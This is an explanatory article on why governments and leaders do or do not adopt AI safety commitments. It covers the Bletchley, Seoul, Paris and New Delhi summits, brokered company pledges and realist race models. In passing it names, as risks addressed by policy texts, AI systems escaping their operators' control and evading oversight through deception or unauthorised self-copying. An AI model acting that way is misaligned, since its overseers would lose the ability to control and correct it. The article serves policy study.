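# Why some governments and leaders adopt AI safety commitments and others do not

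## What counts as an AI safety commitment and which governments have made one

An AI safety commitment is a government's public promise or legal duty to reduce serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI). These harms include attacks on computer networks, help for people who want to build biological weapons, and AI systems that escape their operators' control. Governments have declared such commitments on their own, agreed them with other states, and written them into domestic law. Many concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these systems.

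Heads of government took up AI safety in November 2023, when the United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Three more summits followed, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Over the same three years, the European Union (EU) passed a statute on AI, one American president ordered AI companies to report their safety tests and the next revoked the order, and the leaders of the United States and China reached an understanding about AI in war. These governments faced much the same AI systems but made very different promises, and some changed course within months. Researchers have several rival explanations for such choices, most of which they developed for older problems such as nuclear weapons and treaties, because statistical evidence on AI itself is still thin.

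### Five forms of commitment

Commitments differ in who makes the promise, who receives it and what happens if the promiser breaks it. Nearly all take one of five forms.

A multilateral declaration is a text that many governments adopt together, usually without legal force. The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is typical. The governments agreed that frontier models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether someone misused them or their makers lost control of them. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write domestic policies to match, but they allowed approaches to differ with national circumstances, so a government could sign the declaration and change almost nothing.

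A bilateral understanding is an agreement between two governments, often an informal one. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted a human involved in any decision to launch a major military operation (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters report in The Straits Times). Neither side had explained how this would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Outsiders often have only officials' accounts of what such an understanding contains.

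A domestic law creates duties that courts or regulators can enforce. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The legislature must vote again to repeal a law, so a law usually outlasts the government that passed it.

An executive order, or an agency set up by the executive, is quicker to make and to undo. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to give the federal government their safety test results, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Most of the agencies are AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models and research their dangers. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), leaders supported one another's efforts to create or expand these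 institutes.

The last form is a company pledge that a government brokers. The firms make the promise, and the government convenes them, lends its prestige and publishes the result. The British and South Korean governments did this in May 2024 with 16 firms. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the firms, which included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Zhipu, a Chinese developer. Each firm promised to publish a framework for measuring the risks of its models and to state the level at which it would consider a risk intolerable. In the extreme case, according to the UK government, the firms would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring the risk below that level.

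Trump brokered a second pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is his administration's preferred name for AI). The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists its four layers: controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it pursues the aims its makers intend, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from both the team and the auditor. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, were at the White House that day but did not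 sign, although both companies had joined the Seoul pledge two years earlier.

A brokered pledge is only indirectly a government's commitment, because the government shows what it would like companies to do but promises nothing about its own conduct. Leaving such pledges out would still distort the record. A count of declarations alone would include the Trump administration's refusal to sign the one at the Paris summit in February 2025, but it would miss the accord the administration brokered 19 months later, in which six firms backed outside audits. Those audits are a more specific measure than anything in the Paris declaration.

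### Safety commitments and restraint

Most of these promises concern testing, reporting and oversight, and they allow development to continue. The most detailed example from the summits is the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The ministers accepted a role in promoting credible outside evaluation of frontier models that could pose severe risks. They also agreed to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, the levels at which a model's risks would be severe unless mitigated. The abilities that worried them included giving non-state groups meaningful help in making or using chemical or biological weapons. They were also concerned about a model's ability, or tendency, to evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Measures like these require a government to spend money and accept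 some friction with its companies, but not to give up any capability.

Restraint is a commitment to give up or delay a capability or use that the state could otherwise have. The Shenzhen understanding is an example, if the two governments keep to it, because neither could let a machine decide to start a major military operation, even where a machine would decide faster. Bessent presented this as separate from the competition over technology, and in the same interview he defended tighter American limits on China's access to advanced chips. Nobody has published a definition of "major", which leaves the governments room to interpret it. The firms' promise at Seoul to stop development in the extreme case also resembles restraint, but companies made that promise, and they set their own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate".

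An explanation that fits one kind of commitment may not fit another. A government competing with a rival has little reason to refuse a shared testing guideline, but good reason to refuse a weapons limit that the rival might quietly ignore. The summits are poor evidence about weapons limits because the participants kept military AI off the agenda. Digital Watch's copy of the Paris text, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), opens with a note limiting the text to civil uses, in line with the practice at the earlier summits. Governments have dealt with military AI in separate declarations.

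### The summit series

The table uses the official texts to show the number of signatories and the position of five governments (counting the EU as one). Seoul has two rows because leaders and ministers adopted separate texts on successive days.

| Summit and text | Signatories | US | UK | China | India | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023, declaration | 28 states and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
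| Seoul, 21 May 2024, leaders' declaration | 10 states and the EU | Yes | Yes | Not named | Not named | Yes |
| Seoul, 22 May 2024, ministers' statement | 27 states and the EU | Yes | Yes | Not named | Yes | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025, statement | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026, declaration | 90 states, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

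Press counts differ from these, mostly because governments kept signing after the summits ended. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year late, in October 2024. The Paris list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 58 states, and The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) gives the same figure. A day later, AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) put the number at 61, citing the French presidency, whose officials had said more signatures were possible. The New Delhi total was 88 countries and organisations on 21 February 2026. Three days later it was 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), and the list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 92 entries.

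Much of the growth from 28 states at Bletchley to 58 in Paris comes from the way EU members signed. Six EU members signed the Bletchley Declaration in their own names, and all 27 did so in Paris, which accounts for 21 of the 30 additional states. Those 27 signatures should not be treated as independent decisions, because the members had voted together beforehand. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), a notice to the member states' delegations, records that every delegation had voted to endorse the statement by 6 February, four days before the summit opened.

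The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records the outcome of a meeting on the second day at Bletchley, where a smaller group of ten states and the EU discussed the testing of frontier models with ten technology companies. The ten states were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The same ten adopted the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later. China and India had joined the general warning at Bletchley but were in neither of these narrower texts, though India did join the Seoul ministers' statement. Their absence does not prove that they refused, since the hosts may not have asked them. However, the leaders' declaration in Seoul called for cooperation "to protect and promote democratic values", a phrase that the Chinese government would have had trouble signing.

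The safety commitments grew weaker as the lists of signatories grew longer. Ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds ready for the summit in France, but the Paris statement does not mention thresholds. Its signatories commended the work of the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but most of the text covers access, open models, jobs, energy and development. The only passage on continuing work against risks is about the integrity of information.

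The change went further in New Delhi, where the declaration contains neither the word "safety" nor the word "risk". The participants recognised the importance of security in AI systems and pointed to "industry-led voluntary measures" and a shared collection of tools and benchmarks that countries may choose to use. Iran, Israel, Russia and Ukraine all endorsed the declaration, which suggests that it required little. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week big on investment and thinner on binding commitments. Company pledges changed in the same way. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported that the first of the voluntary commitments firms announced in New Delhi was about evidence on jobs and skills. On a strict reading of the definition above, the New Delhi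 declaration barely qualifies as an AI safety commitment, so the United States and Britain did not return to their 2023 position by endorsing it in 2026.

Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva in June 2027, and Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) names the United Arab Emirates as host for 2028. Swiss politicians do not share a single position on how much the Geneva summit should focus on safety. According to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*, the government plans to concentrate on innovation and the conditions for trustworthy development, while members of parliament from all six parliamentary groups want the summit to focus on global risks and produce verifiable results.

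### One state, several answers

The United States signed at Bletchley and signed both texts in Seoul under Biden. It refused in Paris three weeks after Trump took office, then endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later with Trump still president. Britain followed the same pattern. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government hosted Bletchley and co-hosted Seoul, and the Labour government that followed refused in Paris and then endorsed in New Delhi. In both countries the refusal came after a change of government, so the new leader is an obvious possible explanation, but both later endorsed the New Delhi declaration without another change of government. China is listed in the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts but in neither Seoul text, and Xi led China throughout. Of the five governments in the table, only the EU signed every text.

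Part of the variation must come from differences in what the texts asked for, but governments also responded differently to the same text. France and the United Kingdom are both nuclear-armed American allies with permanent seats on the UN Security Council and economies of similar size. France hosted the Paris summit and signed its statement, while the United Kingdom attended but declined to sign. Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea all rely on American military protection, but they signed the statement even though the United States had turned it down. The two strongest AI powers also split, as China signed and the United States did not.

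The Paris list is weak evidence that some governments followed the American lead. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which all have security ties to the United States, signed at Bletchley but are also missing from the Paris list. However, some of the four may be among the late signatories in the French count of 61, and a government can miss a non-binding declaration because of administrative delay.

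Governments' stated motives are of limited help in explaining why they refuse to sign. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that neither the US nor Britain gave a reason when the news broke. AL24 News later attributed both refusals to concerns about national interests and regulation. A leader could cite those concerns because of worry about a rival, pressure from industry or a settled dislike of regulation.

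### Where an explanation might lie

Researchers usually sort explanations like these using a scheme that Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, set out in *Man, the State, and War* (1959). Waltz found that earlier thinkers had looked for the cause of war in one of three places, which he called images: human nature and the conduct of individuals; the internal make-up of states, such as their constitutions and economies; and the international system, in which no authority stands above the states to enforce their agreements or protect one from another. Scholars now call these the individual, state and system levels of analysis and use them for many questions besides war.

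The five rival explanations of AI safety commitments fit on these levels, with some overlap. Rivalry and relative power is a system-level explanation, in which a state commits when the promise does not set it back against its competitors. The explanation based on allies and institutions is also mainly system-level, but it focuses on ties between states, through which governments imitate, learn from or give way to one another. The explanation based on leaders is at the individual level, since it traces policy to the person in the top office. Domestic politics is a state-level explanation, in which parties, voters and companies press for or against a commitment. The explanation based on beliefs spans the individual and state levels, because a leader may hold a conviction about AI alone or share it with a whole party or ministry.

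A leader effect is the difference in policy due to who holds the top office, when the country's situation is otherwise the same. The American refusal in Paris does not by itself prove a leader effect, because between Seoul and Paris control of the Senate changed along with the presidency, AI systems improved, and the proposed text was different. Threat perception is what decision-makers believe about the size and source of a danger. Two governments can read the same alarming test result and draw opposite conclusions, one fearing the model and the other fearing that a rival might build it first.

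Waltz thought that each image was incomplete without the others. In his account, war is possible because nothing in the international system reliably prevents it, while the decisions of particular leaders and states cause particular wars. A similar explanation is plausible for AI commitments. Every government lacks an enforcer who could punish a partner for cheating, which may well be why strong commitments are rare everywhere. But a condition common to all states cannot explain why France signed in Paris and the United Kingdom did not. To explain that difference, a theory of the system has to include something that varies between states, and its defenders usually point to relative power.

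## The view that rivalry and relative power decide

On the structural view, a government's promises about AI follow from its position among other states, whoever governs it. A country that leads in frontier AI will refuse limits that might let a rival catch up. Structural realists, including Waltz and John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago, developed this way of thinking.

They argue that no state can rely on a rival's promise because no authority above states can enforce it, a condition scholars call anarchy. Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, applies this reasoning to 226 years of competition between great powers. A summary of his article, published by India's World under the same title, quotes the central claim: "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete".

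If states have no choice, it hardly matters who runs them. Gowan's *A Calculus of Power*, an essay on Mearsheimer's work, compares the states in such theories to black boxes or billiard balls, whose domestic arrangements an analyst can ignore. Craig (2025) points out that if systemic forces settle the outcome, a person's moral concerns can make no difference to it. Nor would it be enough for every state to become a democracy, since Waltz (2000) held that a shared political form might remove some causes of war but never all of them. Applied to AI, the theory implies that a president who feared the technology would still race to develop it, because the rival would not stop.

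Realists built the theory to explain wars and armaments, so applying it to AI safety commitments is an analogy. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the analogy as a formula in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Under this formula, a country that slows down to make its systems safer loses security for as long as its rival keeps going. The paper leaves accidents out of the formula on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and loss of control over AI a later one. Much of the disagreement about the structural view is over whether that omission is reasonable.

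### The security dilemma

Two states can end up in a race without either wanting to attack. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) gave the standard account. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A homeowner can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but states seldom have that option. Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, and any navy of that size could also raid coasts and cut off colonies. AI can likewise be used for both defense and attack, since a model that helps engineers find and repair flaws in their own country's networks can also find flaws in foreign ones.

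Jervis used two games to explain why states in this position find it hard to agree. In the stag hunt, which he took from Rousseau, the hunters catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. If one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter likes the shared stag best, so they will cooperate if they trust one another. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates. If they play only once, both defect, although both would have done better if they had both cooperated.

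Trust can solve the stag hunt but not a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, so it matters which game describes AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues for the stag hunt, which it calls a "trust dilemma". It argues that artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would be so dangerous to build that a state would hold back if it believed its rival would too.

Such belief is hard to sustain because, as Jervis pointed out, a government cannot bind its successors, and "new leaders can come to power". In the structural view, changes of leader therefore matter only as a reason to distrust the other side's promises.

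In Jervis's account, the dilemma is worst when a state would suffer badly if it kept a promise and the other side broke it. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see. Opponents of a crash programme to build the American hydrogen bomb reasoned this way. They thought the United States was secure enough to withstand a Soviet lead, while supporters of the programme thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe nearly certain. Jervis concluded that decision-makers act on how vulnerable they feel, which can differ from how vulnerable their state actually is.

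Some realists allow less room for judgement. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Rosato (2026) finds that great powers always face this dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If he is right, the understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen is either a rare exception or too weak to affect the competition. On Jervis's account, the understanding could last, provided neither country would lose much if the other cheated.

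### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the argument into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

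Once a team wins, the outcome depends only on that team's safety level, *s*. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

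The model assumes a Nash equilibrium, in which each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others pick. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety level, *s*, by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1 in *n* chance of winning, and in that event it now runs a slightly higher risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

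Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When teams know everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins. Its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to the maximum of 1, so a long lead allows it to be careful. The table applies their formulas with *µ* set at 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
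|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk in this model. A higher *µ*, meaning that capability counts for more and corner-cutting for less, also makes the race safer. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but lowers it when teams know only their own capability and capability counts for much more than corner-cutting. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely.

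In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, the race is safest when no team knows anything, a result that surprised them. Later work qualifies this. According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, states compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Teams in the 2013 model choose once, so they use information only to decide how much risk to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms watch each other and adjust their speed continuously, and a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. If governments behave more like these firms, the testing and reporting that ministers endorsed in Seoul would make restraint easier.

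Economists now largely take it for granted that competition leads to underinvestment in safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes this effect as familiar and tries to work out its size. But the results of such models are deduced from assumptions, and none is evidence that a particular government refused a particular text because of a race.

### When racing pays

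A simpler example with two states shows how heavily the case for racing depends on the risk of an accident. Suppose a state that races gains 10 points and its rival loses 10. Each state that races also adds a probability *q* of an accident in which both states lose 100 points. If both race, their gains cancel out and they face both risks. The table shows the expected result for one state, with the two accident risks added together.

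| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 0 | −10 − 100*q* |
| State races | 10 − 100*q* | −200*q* |

In either column, switching from restraint to racing changes the state's result by 10 − 100*q*. Whatever the rival does, racing is the better choice when *q* is below 0.10 and restraint is better when it is above 0.10. At a *q* of 0.05, for example, a state that races alone gets 5. If both race, each gets −10, although each would have got 0 if both had held back, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At a *q* of 0.15, a state that races alone gets −5, so no enforcer is needed to stop it.

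Adding the risks together slightly overstates the chance of an accident, since two accidents could happen at once. If the risks are independent and a second accident does no further harm, the best choice in a narrow band from 0.10 to about 0.113 is to copy the rival. This makes the game a stag hunt, in which the outcome depends on whether the rivals trust each other.

Although the table doesn't identify who governs, the prediction depends on what the decision-maker believes, because no government can look up *q*. In the same country and against the same rival, a president who puts *q* at 0.02 will race, while one who puts it at 0.20 will hold back. Informed people do disagree about the risk. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) cite survey data in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, though those answers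 concern the overall danger, not the part that one racing state would add.

The gain from racing is also partly a matter of judgement. If a leader values it at 30 instead of 10, racing is worthwhile up to a *q* of 0.30. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of this situation, in which officials accept a double-digit risk of losing control because they consider falling behind intolerable.

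Defenders of the structural view can reply that a country's position shapes its leaders' beliefs, so successive governments of the same country will study the same evidence and settle on much the same *q*. Researchers can test this claim by comparing governments before and after a change of leader.

The other reply removes *q* from the calculation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a race in which a catastrophe would hit everyone equally, whatever the second state did. Each state's expected loss from catastrophe is then the same whether it races or holds back, so even an enormous catastrophe deters nobody. In the example above, a second racer would add no risk of its own. A state whose rival was already racing would get −100*q* if it raced and −10 − 100*q* if it held back, so it would race at any *q*. This applies only when the rival is racing. A state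 whose rival holds back still faces the original choice, so beliefs about *q* still affect whether the race begins.

Fudenberg and Koh's more elaborate model has a similar threshold but adds a middle zone. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and the danger grows as the leading firm's capability moves further beyond it. The firms always race when the danger is low and always hold back when it is high. In between, either pattern can sustain itself, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh model companies that care only about profit, but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

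### Leading, following and non-frontier states

Supporters of the structural view usually predict that the leading state will refuse to commit. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, published two weeks before the Paris summit, McBride and Thierer (2025) wanted the United States to talk to other countries about safety but thought it "foolish" to accept binding limits, because rivals would use the time to catch up or overtake it. When discussing AI policy, Trump has also pointed to the American lead.

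If everyone obeyed a freeze, the leader would stay ahead, so the rivalry argument against a freeze also depends on the premise that rivals would cheat. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) say they believe that China favours AI arms control because it is behind and because it intends to break the rules while American courts enforce them in the United States. They cannot point to a broken AI treaty, so they rely on China's record in trade agreements and on German and Soviet violations of arms treaties. Their argument is also less structural than it first appears, because it depends on the difference between a state with independent courts and a state under one party's control, which an account based only on relative power would leave out.

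Formal models often imply that the leading state should pause rather than race. In the pattern of restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the firm in front moves a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. The firm behind always races. Roussel and colleagues reach a similar result for states that choose between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A leader that fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway may pause while the laggard, which fears catastrophe less, tries to overtake. The temptation to race is strongest when the two are almost level. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. However, the result about leaders and laggards does not depend on sharing that aim.

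A long lead can therefore justify either speed or caution. Dodge and Hochberg recommend speed because they see China as the danger. The two models allow for a pause because they include the risk of a disaster that would harm both sides. Knowing only that the United States is ahead is not enough to predict which policy it would choose.

A state that trails in AI has a clear interest in rules that slow the leader but a weaker interest in obeying them, so it is likely to speak well of international agreements and keep building. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that if a laggard is weak or the rivalry is moderate, it holds back from using a dangerous technology until it has caught up. In a bitter rivalry, a more capable laggard may take the risk sooner. The leader can sometimes secure the laggard's restraint through a trade. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager,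 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the prize for coming first is high, such a pact works only if the gap between the two is neither too wide nor too narrow.

States that build no frontier AI have the least to lose directly from a limit on frontier models, and it would give them some influence over the countries that have such models, so they should sign readily. McBride and Thierer complained that governments that neither build nor use AI were asking for a seat at the table. These states also want access to the technology. *The Great AI Game*, an analysis by the Austrian research institute oiip, describes how open models, which anyone can download, catch up with the best systems within months and give second-tier states access to advanced AI. Such states might therefore support testing rules for American and Chinese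 companies but object to any limit on open models.

The signatures in Paris match these predictions quite well. The leading state refused, the main follower signed, and so did dozens of countries with no frontier AI. It is harder to explain why the United States signed at Bletchley and in Seoul, when it was also ahead, or why the United Kingdom refused in Paris when France, a country of similar power, signed. None of these declarations had legal force, so a structural realist who set aside the earlier ones because they required nothing of states would have to set aside Paris too. The American lead may have shrunk before Paris, because the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, three weeks before the summit. That would fit the timing of the American refusal, but it would not explain the British one.

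### Research capacity in eight countries

No one has yet statistically tested the structural view on AI safety commitments, but one comparative study addresses a related question. Sun and Chen (2025), in *Destined for Balance?*, asked why some governments concentrate control over AI in central bodies while others spread it among local authorities, companies and researchers. They compared Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Russia, Singapore and the United States on three conditions: income per person, AI research capacity and ethical risk. Research capacity is the closest of the three to relative power, and they measured it with publications, patents, AI systems, supercomputers and private investment.

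Eight countries are too few for ordinary statistics, so the study used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that reliably accompany an outcome. Each country receives a score from 0 to 1 for how fully it belongs to a set. In the set of countries with strong research capacity, the United States scored 0.98, Germany 0.54 and Russia 0.05. Each country is also scored on the outcome, here decentralised governance. If strong research capacity were always enough to produce decentralised governance, no country would score higher on the first than on the second. Consistency measures how close the data come to this. It is calculated by adding up the smaller of each country's two scores, which gives 2.91, and dividing by the total research score of 3.38, for a result of 0.86.

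Sun and Chen found that countries with high income and strong research capacity, such as China, the United States and Germany, tend to have decentralised governance. Countries with weak research capacity tend to have centralised governance if they also have high income, as in Russia and Brazil, or high ethical risk, as in India. Singapore and France did not fit this pattern, since Singapore was more centralised than its research score implied and France was less centralised. Sun and Chen concluded that income and research capacity matter more than ethical risk.

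That conclusion is fragile. When they applied a stricter consistency threshold, high income and strong research capacity were enough for decentralised governance only if ethical risk was also high. Their measures of cause and outcome also partly overlap, because they counted open models and datasets as signs of decentralisation, and countries with large research sectors tend to produce more of both. They also write that no federal executive order governed AI in the United States, although Biden's order on safety tests was in force in December 2024, when their count of policies ended.

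The larger difficulty is that the study measures how centralised control over AI is, not whether governments adopt safety commitments. A government can centralise control to promote its national champions, to censor or to prevent accidents, and all three would look alike in these scores. China and the United States score as the two most decentralised countries, yet they made opposite choices in Paris two months after the count ended. The study also has no variable for the leader or the governing party and only one observation per country, so it cannot show whether a new government with the same research capacity would have chosen differently.

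## The view that allies, institutions and imitation spread commitments

Governments read one another's laws, attend the same summits and depend on the same partners, but Sun and Chen treated each government's decision as independent when they compared eight of them. Political scientists use "diffusion" to mean the spread of a policy between governments through learning, imitation, pressure or market access. If diffusion drives AI safety commitments, two countries of equal power can choose differently because they have different partners.

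Similar laws do not prove diffusion, because governments may be reacting to the same event. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the EU hurried to add generative models to its draft AI Act and governments met at Bletchley in 2023, the year after ChatGPT set off a wave of interest in AI. Each government could have acted without looking at the others. Social scientists call the difficulty of telling diffusion apart from separate reactions to the same event Galton's problem, and they try to solve it by looking for evidence that a shared shock would not produce.

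### Four routes

A government learns when it studies the results of a policy elsewhere and changes its own plans. If governments learn from one another, adoption should be uneven, because they will copy what worked, drop what failed, and wait until there are results to study. Something like this happened after California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which placed duties on AI developers, the companies that supply their computing power, and auditors. It also required a "kill switch", the ability to shut a model down completely. Companies fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to CSIS, the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York all leave out the kill switch. Because S.B. 1047 never took effect, legislators could learn from it what would pass, but they had no results to show whether its rules would prevent accidents.

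Governments imitate when they copy a policy because a respected government has it, without studying its results. Researchers therefore look for borrowed details, especially those that remain in the copy after the original policy has ended. Biden's order on safety tests applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computing, and CSIS finds that it inspired the similar thresholds in many state bills. California still used a computing threshold in the frontier AI law it enacted in September 2025, months after Trump had revoked the order. Legislators may also have had a practical reason to keep the threshold, since a developer knows how much computing it has used before anyone has tested the model.

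A powerful partner can also apply pressure by attaching conditions to money, trade or protection. If the pressure works, the weaker government should act soon after the demand, and the most dependent governments should act first. Within the United States, the federal government has pressed states to regulate AI less. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended limiting some federal funding for states with burdensome AI rules, and in December he signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that same month, and Illinois has since approved a frontier AI law. Both states acted despite the threats, but a country that relies on American troops might find it harder to resist.

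A large market's rules spread through the companies that sell there. A firm that wants to sell in the EU must follow the AI Act wherever it is based. Once it has paid for the staff and procedures, it loses little if its own government requires the same things, and it may want a matching law at home so that its competitors bear the same costs. Scholars often call this the Brussels effect. It should lead other countries to follow the EU's definitions closely in their own laws, starting with countries whose firms sell a lot to Europe.

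Researchers have only begun to apply these ideas to AI. *The politics of AI governance*, a project at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, examines how AI policies spread between countries and how the features of a policy and of the country adopting it affect that spread. It also considers why some governments move from broad principles to specific arrangements for regulation and oversight. Its public description gives these aims but no results. The two questions are related, since a policy may spread widely just because it requires little, as the growing lists of signatories at the civilian summits suggest.

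### Convergence among frontier AI laws

The closest comparison of texts so far, by CSIS, covers nine frameworks: six American state bills, the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, the pledge that companies made in Seoul, and a proposal that the AI company Anthropic wrote for legislators. All nine call on developers to write a safety framework, assess the risks of their models, take steps to reduce those risks, and publish the framework, often with sensitive passages removed.

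The frameworks differ much more over which models and harms they cover. American bills often apply only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, or to companies above a certain level of spending or revenue. The EU sets a lower threshold and can also designate smaller models it considers dangerous. The current American bills define a catastrophe as more than 50 or 100 deaths, depending on the bill, or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU also covers large-scale manipulation, violations of rights and environmental harm.

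This pattern is only weak evidence for the Brussels effect, because a company that already complies in Europe gains most when the rules at home use the same definitions, and the states did not adopt the EU's. The deadlines for reporting incidents fit the Brussels effect better. California and the EU code both vary them by severity, while New York set a single deadline of 72 hours. But leading companies had already accepted the four shared measures at Seoul in May 2024, before any of the state laws in the comparison. CSIS also finds that the most burdensome bills failed while the modest ones, which resemble industry practice, became law. Legislators in Europe and America may therefore have drawn on the same companies rather than on one another. CSIS describes a "complex coevolution between governments and companies".

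The selection of cases also makes convergence look stronger than it is. CSIS chose frameworks that deal with frontier models, so it left out every government that considered such rules and decided against them. It picked Anthropic's proposal over other companies' frameworks partly because Anthropic meant it to inform the debate on state bills, so some resemblance between the proposal and the bills is unsurprising.

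### The declarations on military AI

Four agreements on military AI, none of them legally binding, test more directly whether allies follow the United States, because it wrote one, joined two and stayed out of the most recent. Three come from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in The Hague in February 2023. The United States announced the other, its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in the same month.

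| Text | Endorsers, including the US where it joined | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | 57 or more | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 46 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 at the summit, 45 by July | No | No |

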